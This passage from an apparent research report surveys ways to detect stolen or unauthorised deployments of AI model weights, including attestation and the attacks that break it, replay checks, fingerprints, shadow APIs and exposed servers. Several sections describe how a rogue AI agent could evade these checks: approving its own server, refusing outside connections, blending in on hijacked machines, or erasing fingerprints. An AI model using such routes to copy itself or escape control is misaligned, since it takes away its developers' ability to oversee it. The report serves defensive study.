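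Chuang and colleagues could use that key to forge evidence for any machine. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a report from a different computer, while running GPU work without any protection. Someone who did this to Heron's developer could pass step 3 with an ordinary server, receive the decryption key in step 5, and end up with readable weights and a genuine certificate.

Several attacks since then have needed no physical access. CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) reports a flaw in five generations of AMD processors that threatens the integrity of protected virtual machines. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed Fabricked, another attack on AMD's protection, which worked every time in their tests, according to Tom's Hardware. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* describes two more such attacks from November 2026, Mior and Skyfall. It also describes DDRop, a September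 attack that requires brief physical access.

Most of these attacks need control of the hypervisor, the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones.

| Attack | Access the attacker needs | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | The physical machine and its operating system | Secrecy of memory on Intel and AMD; Intel's attestation |
| StackWarp (January 2026) | Privileged control of the host | Integrity: the attacker can run code inside an AMD-protected machine |
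| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host's software | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation, on AMD |
| DDRop (September 2026) | The host's software, plus brief physical access to insert a circuit board costing under $200 | Freshness of memory on Intel and AMD: the processor reads old data as if it were current |
| Mior (November 2026) | The hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware | Secrecy and integrity of memory, and attestation, on AMD |
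| Skyfall (November 2026) | The hypervisor | Secrecy of memory on AMD |

The chip makers responded differently to physical and software attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail because SEV-SNP was never meant to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD told SecurityWeek that StackWarp patches for its server chips had been available since July 2025, and it rated the flaw low severity. Fixes for Mior have taken longer to reach customers. AMD's firmware fix is dated 12 August 2026, but AMD planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware only in December.

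Leaving out physical attacks is reasonable for a bank that rents protected machines from a large cloud company, because the bank can rely on the company's locks and guards. The omission matters much more to a developer deciding whether to trust an unknown host with secret weights, because the host may be the attacker and has the machine on its premises. Even a reputable data centre has some exposure. KU Leuven (2025) disclosed another physical attack, Battering RAM, which maintenance staff could carry out without leaving a trace.

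A rogue AI agent can't open a server and insert a circuit board, so it would need human help with TEE.fail or DDRop. Software attacks are the greater concern when an agent acts alone. An agent that only rents or hacks a virtual machine doesn't control the hypervisor beneath it, but one that takes over a whole physical server or administers its developer's cluster might. In October 2025, The Hacker News (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

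Chuang and colleagues suggest that users accept evidence only from specific processors they know are in secure locations. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) explores the related idea of providing assurance that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre. Heron's developer could easily get a list of chips from its one cloud partner. But a university or small company that owns its hardware would struggle to prove that its server room is secure, which would add to the burden that enrolment already places on small lawful hosts.

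### Expiry and revocation

The simplest way to revoke a server's certificate is to stop renewing it. If certificates last one hour, a server that loses its approval can keep presenting a valid one for at most an hour, and half an hour on average.

Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce this delay but make lawful servers depend more on the verifier. A host with 100,000 inference servers and one-hour certificates would need about 28 renewals a second. If the verifier or issuer failed for more than an hour, every lawful certificate would expire, and customers who required a valid certificate would have to stop using the service. A host might reasonably choose longer lifetimes for small models and shorter ones for a model whose theft would be dangerous.

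An expired certificate doesn't remove the weights from a server that has already decrypted them. The serving program could delete them and shut down when a renewal fails, as long as it is still running as intended. Birkholz and colleagues describe a sturdier mechanism, though its purpose is to defeat malicious software that blocks restarts. A protected timer restarts the machine unless the timer regularly receives recent proof that the system is healthy. On an inference server, a restart would clear the readable weights from memory, and the server would have to pass the checks again to get the decryption key. Neither mechanism would affect a copy on a thief's own machine.

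Revocation also has to cover software and chips. When someone finds a flaw in a serving program, the developer should remove its digest from the approved list. If a chip's signing key leaks, the verifier has to reject all evidence signed with it. This is harder because forged reports look like real ones. The verifier might still notice that one processor's key was used to sign reports for more servers than a single processor could run.

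Mior shows how awkward these decisions could become. Between the disclosure in November 2026 and the arrival of the new platform firmware, a verifier would have to either reject lawful AMD servers that their owners could not fully update or accept reports that might be forged.

### The cost in speed and engineering

The protection need not slow a model down much. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research group, measured just under 1% added delay for a model with about 32 billion parameters on an NVIDIA H100, using prompts of about 8,000 tokens. The system was a research prototype. A frontier model spread across many GPUs could slow down more, because the hardware also has to encrypt the traffic between them.

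The main alternative is a zero-knowledge proof, which can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the weights or relying on a chip maker's key. But MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* estimates that it slows inference by several orders of magnitude.

For most providers, the engineering work is likely to be a bigger burden than the lost speed. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that attestation at commercial scale needs suitable hardware and a key management system that doesn't yet exist for AI.

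### Who would run the verifier

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put the key service, which ultimately controls who can decrypt the weights. The easiest choice is the cloud company's own key service. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the protected hardware. The cloud company could also bypass the policy.

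A key service on the developer's own machines removes these risks, but the developer has to build it securely and validate the evidence correctly. The third choice is to run the key service inside a protected machine, so that the key never leaves that machine. This is the hardest to build and, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is effectively what the research organisation RAND requires for its two highest security levels for model weights.

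None of these choices would by itself stop an unauthorised internal job if the same administrators control the cluster, the approved list and the key service. An AI agent with those administrators' privileges could approve its own server and receive a valid certificate. Ristea and Mavroudis similarly point out that attestation doesn't protect outsiders from a provider that controls the whole attestation system. A developer could require a second team to approve each new digest, or give an outside body a veto. Anthropic is exploring arrangements in which other parties inspect the trusted code and run their own key servers.

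An outside verifier needs to know what an approved digest stands for. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting all parties read the serving program's source code and build it themselves. If the build process is fully reproducible, everyone gets the same digest and nobody has to trust the company that made the official copy. The verifier would also learn when and where each operator starts its servers, which a business might want to keep from a competitor or a government.

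A public verifier for many developers and hosts would also need a common format for approved digests. IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a proposed format that was on its tenth numbered draft in March 2026.

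## Experiments that check which model a server is running

Hardware attestation depends on evidence signed by the server's own chips, and researchers have forged such evidence. A developer can also test the server's answers, because anyone who has the original model can check whether the answers resemble its output.

### Recomputing logged answers

The most exact check is to run the model again. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, designed such a check for a developer whose own inference server may have been taken over. An intruder there might not be able to upload a huge weight file unnoticed, but could hide pieces of the weights in the wording of ordinary answers to an accomplice who poses as a customer. The check has three steps:

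1. A gateway logs every prompt and answer, along with the model version, the code version and the random seed.
2. A separate verification server picks some of the logged answers at random and recomputes them with a trusted copy of the model.
3. The verification server scores how plausible each token of the logged answer is, and security staff investigate if the scores are too low.

The seed makes an answer repeatable. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random. The random numbers come from a formula that starts from the seed, so the same model, prompt and seed should always give the same answer. vLLM, the serving program that Palisade's agents installed, adds a seeded random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total.

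The verification server feeds the prompt and the whole logged answer into the model, which computes the probabilities for every position in one pass. This usually processes three to ten times as many tokens per second as generating the answer again would.

But even two honest runs can differ. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a busy server may change the order from one request to the next. When two tokens are nearly tied, the rounding can change which one the model picks. Rinberg and colleagues sent the same prompt and seed to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times and found that the answers split at about 5% of the points where they could have. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on their own machine, the answers split at only 0.2% of those points.

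A check that required exact matches would therefore flag honest servers. Rinberg and colleagues instead estimate the probability that an honest server with that seed would choose the logged token, given the usual rounding noise. They flag the token if this probability is below a threshold.

### How much an intruder could still hide

The allowance for noise gives an intruder a little room. If only one token would pass the check at some position, the intruder can't hide anything there. If two tokens would pass, the choice between them can carry one bit of the weights. For a whole answer, the limit is

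hidden bits ≤ Σ log₂ |Aₜ|

where Aₜ is the set of tokens that would pass at position t. Suppose two tokens would pass at 2% of the positions in a 1,000-token answer, and only one everywhere else. The intruder could then hide at most 20 bits. Without the check, a free choice among about 65,000 tokens would carry 16 bits per position, or 16,000 bits in all.

Rinberg and colleagues measured this limit on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check cut the capacity for hidden data to less than 0.5% of its original level. An intruder who could have smuggled out a one-terabyte model in a day would then need more than 200 days. No one simulated an intruder, so the experiment gives no detection rate. It gives an upper bound on what any intruder could leak without being flagged, which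 is more useful than a detection rate against an intruder who uses a new method.

The false-positive rate is less clear. The share of honest tokens wrongly flagged is given as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the main text. At 0.01%, about one honest 500-token answer in twenty would contain a flagged token, but at 1% nearly all of them would. Either way, staff would have to combine scores across many answers before acting. The best way to combine them depends on whether the intruder is using one customer account, one machine or thousands of each, and Rinberg and colleagues leave the choice of method to the developer.

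The developer can check a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. The developer needs a sample of 12,460 to have the same chance of finding at least 100.

The same scoring can reveal that a server is running the wrong model. Rinberg and colleagues report that their scoring method, Token-DiFR, could distinguish a model quantised to four bits from the original almost perfectly using only 300 tokens of output. The method also detects software bugs, which gives developers a second reason to run it.

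### Ledgers, and what the replay assumes

The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- The verification server runs honest code and doesn't leak the weights itself.
- The log includes every answer that leaves the data centre, and nobody can alter it afterwards.
- The intruder can't predict which answers the verification server will check.
- The intruder can't choose or influence the seeds.
- Nothing leaks by another route, such as the timing of the answers.

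Rinberg and colleagues propose protecting the log with two ledgers, one for models and one for prompts and answers. Each would be a Merkle tree, which combines the digests of its entries in pairs until a single digest covers them all. Any change to an entry would change that final digest. The inference server would compute the digest of every model it loads and look for it in the model ledger. Other systems would keep the digests they had seen and check later that the ledgers still contained them. To rewrite the history, an intruder would have to tamper with many systems at once.

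The team tested the replay but not the ledgers. It thanks Jacob Lagerros in the acknowledgements for insights from implementing the scheme in real-world settings, so the idea has had some use outside the experiment.

Of the four cases of unauthorised hosting, the replay is mainly a way to prevent stolen-weights copies. It would do little about an unauthorised internal job that kept its answers inside the data centre, because those answers would never reach the gateway. The job would probably also use approved weights, so a server that checked the model ledger would find nothing wrong either.

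### Asking a server for a random number

A developer can't replay the answers of a server it doesn't control, because it has neither the log nor the seeds, but it can ask the server questions that different models tend to answer differently. For example, language models are bad at choosing at random, and their biases differ. Asked thirty times for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

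Bruckner turned these habits into a behavioural fingerprint in *One Token Is Enough* (2026). The test has ten questions, which ask for random or favourite numbers, letters, words, colours, animals and cities, and for a coin flip. Bruckner put each question in four languages to 165 models on OpenRouter, a platform that resells access to many companies' models, and collected 326,047 answers for $34.44.

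The test compares two sets of answers using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answers in common:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = ½(P + Q)

KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. A server that answered 42 half the time and 37 the other half would have a divergence of 0.31 from Qwen3-Max on that question. The final score is the average over all the combinations in the test.

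To measure accuracy, Bruckner split each model's answers in half and compared the halves with each other and with other models' answers. The median score was 0.140 between halves from the same model and 0.463 between different models. Some scores for same-model and different-model pairs overlap, so any cut-off produces errors. The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the test wrongly rejects genuine models as often as it wrongly accepts different ones.

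| Combinations used | Queries, at 15 each | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 4 | 60 | 13.2% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Bruckner compared Palmyra X5, which the company Writer marketed as its own model, with the open-weight model Qwen3-235B. Their answers scored 0.141 against each other, almost exactly the median for two halves of a single model's answers and less than a third of the median for different models. Bruckner therefore calls the two indistinguishable by this test, but presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation. Anyone can download Qwen3-235B, so the score alone doesn't show that Writer did anything wrong.

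A developer looking for a stolen copy of its model could collect reference answers from the original, whereas a customer needs a trusted source for them. But an error rate of 7.3% is far too high for a wide search. If the developer tested 10,000 unfamiliar endpoints and five served the stolen model, it would find four or five of those, along with about 730 false matches. The test is better suited to checking an endpoint that somebody already suspects.

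Changing the serving set-up also weakens the match. When Bruckner compared the same model at different providers, the median score rose from 0.140 to 0.227. Further training can hide a model's origin. NVIDIA built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from Llama 3.3, but its answers were closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model. However, Cogito v2.1, which its developer trained from a DeepSeek model, still matched the DeepSeek family.

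If a model has no reference of its own, the test can at best suggest a family. Bruckner assigned each model to the family of its nearest neighbour, which was right 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance. Bruckner also left out models that always reason before they answer, because the reasoning changes how they choose. A thief who controls the server could make a stolen model reason before every answer.

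### Watching how a coding agent works

*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes LIDAR, a method that identifies the model behind a coding agent by what the model does instead of what it writes. The model runs on a remote server, but the agent program runs on the tester's computer, so the tester can record every file the agent reads, every edit it makes and every test it runs.

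LIDAR gives an agent three small programming tasks, each in two versions. One task is to fix a bug and run the tests. In its second version, the first test run fails with a temporary error, and LIDAR records whether the agent tries again, looks for the cause or starts changing code. Another task asks for usernames in lower case, but its second version includes an outdated test that requires capital letters to be kept. The third task shows whether the agent checks its own work without being told to.

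Each fingerprint consists of six runs, one for each version of each task. LIDAR converts the runs into 272 measurements and compares these with 15 earlier fingerprints from each known model. The comparison uses the Mahalanobis distance, which gives a difference more weight when the behaviour rarely varies between runs of the same model.

Wang and colleagues tested 24 models from eight families, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in three agent programs. They first used LIDAR to choose among all 24. In a harder test, they gave it references for only 16 models and included four unseen models.

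| Agent program | Correct model, out of 24 known | Known models identified and accepted | Unknown models wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 91.4% | 75.8% | 15.0% |
| OpenHands | 98.9% | 70.8% | 11.7% |
| mini-swe-agent | 96.3% | 73.0% | 12.3% |

The last column matters most for finding stolen models, since most unfamiliar endpoints will be running some other model. LLMmap, an older method that classifies a model's replies to a fixed set of questions, wrongly accepted at least 90% of the unknown models in the same test. LIDAR is a large improvement, but the test included only four unknown models, which is a small sample.

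The fingerprint also worked when a hidden instruction told the model to conceal its identity. In a test on six models, accuracy stayed at 100% in OpenCode and fell from 97% to 92% in mini-swe-agent. Wang and colleagues didn't test a provider that trains one model to behave like another, but they cite work showing that this can fool other fingerprints. A thief has an easier task than such a provider, because a stolen model only has to stop resembling the original.

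LIDAR can't yet identify the model behind an intruding agent from the commands it left on a hacked machine, though this would be useful to the machine's owner. LIDAR needs its own tasks and a separate set of references for each agent program, and Wang and colleagues haven't tested it on agents whose program is unknown.

### Counting tokens

Xi (2026), in *Auditing Anonymous AI Models*, uses evidence that doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Companies sometimes release a new model under a code name to test it before the official launch. Xi's protocol for identifying such models has four stages:

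1. Find archived copies of the model's listing from the day it appeared.
2. Compare its stated limits, such as the longest prompt it accepts, with every other model on the platform.
3. Compare how many tokens the model and each candidate count in the same prompts.
4. Look for supporting evidence in the model's behaviour.

The third stage works because each family of models has its own tokenizer and so counts the same text differently. A provider usually adds hidden instructions to every prompt, so the reported count includes those as well. If two servers share a tokenizer, the difference between their counts comes only from the hidden instructions:

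count_A(prompt) − count_B(prompt) = hidden_A − hidden_B

The difference should therefore stay the same whatever the prompt.

Xi tried this on Ox Alpha, an anonymous model that appeared on OpenRouter on 20 August 2026. Two of its stated limits reduced the platform's 422 models to six candidates. By 23 August, Xi's measurements pointed to the GLM-5.3 line from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and three days later Zhipu revealed that the model was GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi then compared the counts directly:

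| Prompt | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short, English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long, Chinese | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long, English | 197 | 122 | 75 |

Ox Alpha's hidden instructions were evidently 75 tokens longer. Short prompts alone would have been misleading, because an unrelated model, Step-3.7-Flash, also differed from Ox Alpha by exactly 75 tokens on three short prompts. Over a larger set, the difference ranged from 69 to 77. Two other unrelated models would have passed a slightly looser short-prompt test. All three failed once Xi included longer texts.

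The audit takes roughly 100 queries. Its accuracy is hard to judge, because Ox Alpha is the only model that Xi identified while it was still anonymous and whose identity was later confirmed. Xi also checked ten earlier releases, but only to see whether their listings matched the official specifications. Seven matched exactly, and none pointed to the wrong company.

Xi's protocol allows "cannot attribute" as an answer, which is sensible for evidence that might lead to an accusation. Xi declined to identify a model called Aurora because its only known limit was too common. Xi had no usable token counts for another model, Big Pickle, and could only tentatively link it to two GLM models.

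A rogue operator could also withhold token counts, or forge them. Xi simulated an operator who claimed to run GLM-5.3 but ran Kimi, another company's model, and altered the token counts to match GLM-5.3's. The token test did not detect the substitution. It was discovered only because the model identified itself as Kimi when asked, and a careful operator could have suppressed that answer.

Even when a server reports token counts honestly, they identify only the tokenizer. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 gave the same constant difference, so a developer couldn't use this test to tell a stolen GLM model from a related public one.

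### Secret replies planted in the weights

A developer can also prepare for theft by planting a fingerprint in the weights. It chooses a secret prompt and an unlikely reply, then fine-tunes the model until the prompt reliably produces the reply. Heron's developer might train Heron to answer a nonsense string with "copper lantern". If a suspicious endpoint gives the same reply to that string, it is probably running Heron or a model derived from it. Using several such pairs makes a coincidence much less likely.

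To convince a court, the developer would also have to show that it chose the pairs before the dispute began. It could do this by publishing their digest in a dated public log when it finishes the model.

The fingerprint has to survive whatever the thief does to the weights. Recent tests give mixed results:

| Change to the model | What happened to planted fingerprints |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | One older method lost its fingerprint completely and another became unreliable; some newer ones mostly survived |
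| Quantisation | Fingerprints from a newer method still worked |
| Merging with another model | Two older methods quickly lost their fingerprints; one newer method kept nearly all of them |

*KinGuard* (2026) reports the fine-tuning and merging failures and introduces the method that survived merging. Merging blends the weights of two models, here Llama 2 7B and a version specialised in mathematics. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) introduces the other newer method, whose fingerprints survived quantisation and, in most of the models, fine-tuning on general and medical conversations.

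These results are encouraging, but inventors mostly tested their own methods on small models. The fine-tuning was also light. *KinGuard* used at most 52,000 examples, and *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), another study of ownership fingerprints, used 38,400 mathematics problems in one of its tests. Someone able to steal a frontier model might be able to train it for much longer. As Nemotron shows, heavy training can erase a model's natural habits, and it may erase planted ones too.

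A thief could also leave the weights alone and filter the model's inputs and outputs. The server could refuse prompts that look like nonsense, or change a few characters in each prompt before passing it to the model. *KinGuard* tested character changes by deleting 5% or 10% of the characters in the secret prompts. Its own fingerprint still worked every time, while older methods that rely on an exact trigger proved fragile. The server could also have a second model reword every answer, which would turn "copper lantern" into something else. *SIF* (2026), a method for models that handle images, tries to avoid this by spreading the signal through natural-sounding answers, and its tests included a paraphrasing program. Rewording every answer would take the thief much more time and money than blocking a few odd replies, which would take almost no effort or expense.

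If investigators have the suspect model's files, they can identify it without a planted fingerprint. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) compares several ways to recognise a model from its internals. Its own method, which compares how two models process information, gave a similarity close to 1 for every fine-tuned copy. Pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller, eliminated almost all the similarity measured by one method that compares weights directly. A developer that plans to recognise stolen weights by their numerical values should therefore have a second method.

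### Zero-knowledge proofs and checks that customers can run

The strongest check of a remote model is a zero-knowledge proof, the mathematical alternative to attestation. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then sends each answer with a proof that those weights produced it.

Proving which model produced an answer still takes too long to be practical. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 120 studies on the security of AI models sold as online services, reports that a system called zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes per proof for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token for models of about that size. At 900 seconds per token, proving a 300-token answer would take 75 hours.

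TOPLOC, a method that needs less computation, has the provider record a compact summary of the model's internal calculations, which a verifier compares with its own run. The method tolerates rounding noise and can detect a change of model or numerical precision. But Rinberg and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text it liked, run the genuine model over it afterwards and submit a summary that passes.

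Both methods need the provider's cooperation, so neither helps against a thief. Of the 50 defences that Zhou and colleagues examined, only one, model equality testing, lets customers check on their own which model they are getting. It compares samples of a server's answers with samples from the original weights. With an average of ten samples per prompt, it typically caught 77% of altered models. Customers can't use it to identify a closed model because they don't have the weights, but the developer of a stolen model has them.

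Only seven of the 120 studies dealt with what the survey calls service integrity, which includes whether customers get the model they paid for. The survey found that researchers had tested only 30% of the defences on a commercial service. It lists no test of Instructional Fingerprinting, the only planted-fingerprint method it covers, either on a commercial service or against an attacker who adapts to the method.

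### What a match can't settle

Zhou and colleagues define a faithful service with a formula. For every prompt x,

D(S(x), M*(x)) ≤ ε

where S(x) is the distribution of the server's answers, M*(x) is that of the promised model, D is the distance between them and ε allows for harmless noise. A perfect stolen copy has a distance of zero. It would pass every test in this section, including a zero-knowledge proof, because it really is the model.

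A match is still valuable to a developer that has never released its weights. If an unknown company sells answers that match Heron's, and its endpoint also gives Heron's secret replies, the developer has good grounds to investigate. It should first search its own logs for the secret prompt, to rule out a reseller that forwards customers' questions to Heron's own servers. If the prompt is there, the answer came from an authorised server; otherwise, somebody else is probably running the weights.

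The developer could also plant a different secret reply in each hosting partner's copy of the model. If a server gave one of those replies, the developer would know whose copy had leaked, but not who took it.

When a model's weights are open, neither a match nor a valid signature shows much about whether someone had permission to run it. A university's copy of GLM-5.2 would give the same answers whether the university or an intruder had started it.

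All the outside tests also need an endpoint that responds to queries. A criminal who sells access to a stolen model has to provide one, at least to customers. A rogue agent that uses its copy only for its own work can refuse every outside connection, and the developer may never learn that the server exists.

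## Measurements and incidents from systems in use

### Resold access to official models

Researchers already use fingerprint tests on commercial services whose operators don't cooperate. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited shadow APIs, which they defined as services that get around a developer's regional restrictions, resell access to models such as GPT-5 through their own keys or credits, and don't disclose where they send customers' requests. This definition excludes resellers such as OpenRouter, which document their routes.

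To find such services, the team started with papers from two 2024 research conferences, 2,113 of which had public code. Ninety-two of these projects used a language model through an online service, and 21 of the 92 used at least one shadow API. The team then searched the code-sharing site GitHub for the web addresses of those APIs, collected any new addresses from the code it found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. It ended with 17 services, which appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed before the team finished writing. A search that starts from research code will miss services that researchers don't use, so the 17 may not be typical of the market.

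The audit covered three resellers that were popular, open to the public and offered models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It tested eight models at each, for a total of 24 endpoints. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) failed the fingerprint test, and another three gave answers that differed substantially from those of the official service. On a medical benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of the questions correctly through Google, but about 37% through each of the three resellers.

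A failed test doesn't show which model the reseller was running, because hidden instructions, a fault or an unusual configuration can also change a genuine model's answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore report evidence of substitution only when an endpoint's answers match those of a specific other model. Even then, they treat the match as supporting evidence rather than proof, because the test is probabilistic. They used LLMmap, which did badly with unknown models in Wang and colleagues' test, so it could easily have named the wrong substitute if the reference set lacked the reseller's model. The results also cover a single period, and a reseller can switch models at any time.

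The ten endpoints that raised no alarm may matter more for unauthorised use. If any of them offered an OpenAI or Google model, the simplest explanation is that the reseller forwarded each request to the developer's own servers, although the developers' terms forbid reselling keys. Every check on the server would then pass, because an authorised server was running the genuine model, but for a customer whom the developer had declined to serve. To detect the resale, the developer would have to look at its account records, where hundreds of unrelated people might be using one customer's key. Signed answers like those in Sharif's draft would let the reseller's customers detect a substitute model but would not stop the resale.

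### One model name, many services

Open-weight models have many lawful hosts, whose services differ more than the shared name suggests. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied requests that passed through AI Ping, a service that compares hosts and routes requests among them, in the last three months of 2025. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, and 23 of them offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Li and colleagues propose describing each offering as

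S = (v, p, π, W, C, L, R, t)

where v is the model's version, p the host, π the format in which it accepts requests, W the longest text it can handle, C the price, L the speed, R the reliability and t the time of measurement. Two hosts can agree on v and differ on everything else.

Hosts' list prices mostly stayed close to the developers' prices, while speed, text limits and error handling varied widely. In one comparison, choosing among hosts raised the average speed of DeepSeek-V3.2 by about 90% over DeepSeek's official service. The researchers work for the company behind AI Ping, which has a commercial interest in that result. Still, lawful hosts vary so much that a copy on a hijacked machine wouldn't stand out for being slow or badly configured.

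Li and colleagues don't claim that every host was running exactly the weights the developer released. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined whether an outsider could check this. It scored nine developers and seven hosts on what their public documents and ordinary customer access reveal.

| What the developer provides | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Dated or numbered version identifiers | 9 |
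| Documentation of an identifier that stays fixed to one version | 5 |
| A list of the version that each general name currently leads to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact version tested | 1, in part |
| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

Abraham and Bucknall scored the seven hosts on four separate questions, and the nine out of nine in the first row does not extend to them. Only Replicate identifies each deployment by a digest of its contents. It also keeps older versions available, so a customer who noted a digest can request the same version months later. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Together AI, Groq and Fireworks AI offer nothing equivalent. Only Together AI disclosed how far it had quantised each model.

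Replicate shows that a commercial host can publish digests at scale. But a published digest is the host's own statement, so without hardware evidence the customer has to trust that the server is running the version named. One person did all the scoring in the study, though a co-author checked the evidence behind it.

Abraham and Bucknall also found that a developer's retirement schedule can be a poor guide to where its models lawfully run. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon still listed it until 10 September. An investigator who found the model in July and knew only Anthropic's date might have mistaken a lawful server for one running a stolen copy. Six of the nine developers also have terms that forbid benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way, so outside auditors who run a fingerprint test on a suspicious endpoint might breach those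 terms if the endpoint turns out to be genuine.

### Servers that anyone can reach

Unlike commercial hosts, which publish their names, many private inference servers are visible on the internet with no indication of who runs them. For SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, researchers at the security companies SentinelOne and Censys scanned the internet for Ollama, a free program for running open models on one's own hardware. Over 293 days they recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 separate Ollama hosts in 130 countries.

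Most of these hosts were transient. About 36% of them, or 63,000, appeared in the data only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of the observations. More than half were on networks of the kind that serve homes and small offices. The researchers couldn't identify the network type for 16% to 19% of hosts, depending on the method.

The scan did not test whether hosts were lawful or held any credential, so it does not directly count lawful servers without an identity. Presumably most of the owners had installed Ollama themselves and opened it to the internet by changing one setting. The figures are more useful for judging how much work it would take to enrol such servers. A public register would have to reach tens of thousands of people who run a server briefly, often at home, and many entries would soon be out of date.

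The data also give some idea of how well a rogue copy could blend in. Nearly half the hosts had models in the same four-bit format, and the same three model families, Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2, topped every ranking. An agent that installed a mid-sized Qwen model in that format on a hijacked machine would have created one of the most common kinds of server in the data.

Other counts differ widely because they measure different things. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of them behind a web login. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Censys found 63% growth over nine months in AI-related systems exposed to the internet. Both figures come from companies that sell security products, and neither separates inference servers run by their owners from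 those run by intruders.

The most recent scan came closer to making that separation. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open Ollama servers and read the list of models on each. On 4,209 of them (54.8%), the list contained signs that a stranger had accessed the server. These signs included entries whose names suggested that somebody had been marking or testing the machine, found on 3,091 servers, and models that came from a bare IP address instead of a normal model library, found on 1,817.

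These traces show that lawful and unauthorised use often share a machine. They don't show that anyone had installed a self-copying agent, and many may come from automated scanners that left a tag. Ollama's local interface requires no login, so once an owner opens it to the internet, a stranger can add a model and run it on the owner's server. If that server held a deployment identity, the credential would also cover the stranger's model, unless it specified which model digests the server could load. The owner could tell the stranger's model from their own with a list of the models they had installed.

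### Inference on a stolen account

Criminals who steal the keys to a company's cloud account can run models on it at the company's expense, a practice that security firms call LLMjacking. The model is genuine, the server belongs to a lawful provider and the key is valid, but the person using the key doesn't have permission.

Attackers look for such keys. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes decoy servers on which the security company Wiz recorded credential theft and other attacks. Some of the decoys imitated LiteLLM, a program that passes an organisation's requests to many model providers and so tends to hold keys for several of them. The results don't show that the attackers used the stolen credentials to run models.

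Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, mentions a supply chain that resells access to American models at a steep discount, using stolen keys and bulk-registered accounts. A shadow API's customers might therefore be buying inference that a third company is unknowingly paying for. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, which sells fraud detection, set up 14 decoy model servers in late October. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Roughly three-quarters of the requests were only checks of what was available, such as listing the models. About 6% of the addresses sent any request for a model to generate text.

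The provider often can't identify the thief from its records, because requests made with a stolen key look like the paying customer's own. The customer has better evidence because it can compare its invoice with its own logs. If the invoice covers 40 million tokens in a week and the customer's programs recorded 25 million, somebody else probably used the other 15 million. This works only if the customer logs its requests and makes the comparison before the bill becomes ruinous.

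Providers could prevent some of this theft by giving each of the customer's programs a short-lived certificate, as SPIRE does, instead of a key that works from anywhere. The certificate would identify the client rather than the inference server. An attacker who had taken over the customer's LiteLLM server could still send requests from it, so the customer would still have to compare its records.

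Open Ollama servers have no account to examine. SentinelLABS points out that an attacker can use them for free while the owner pays for the electricity. Unless the owner keeps network logs, no record distinguishes the owner's requests from a stranger's.

### Small unauthorised deployments inside AI companies

An agent working inside an AI company doesn't need to steal a key to reach an inference server, because the company has already given it access. METR judged that internal agents plausibly could have started small rogue deployments between 16 February and 16 March 2026, but this finding doesn't describe a deployment that anyone discovered.

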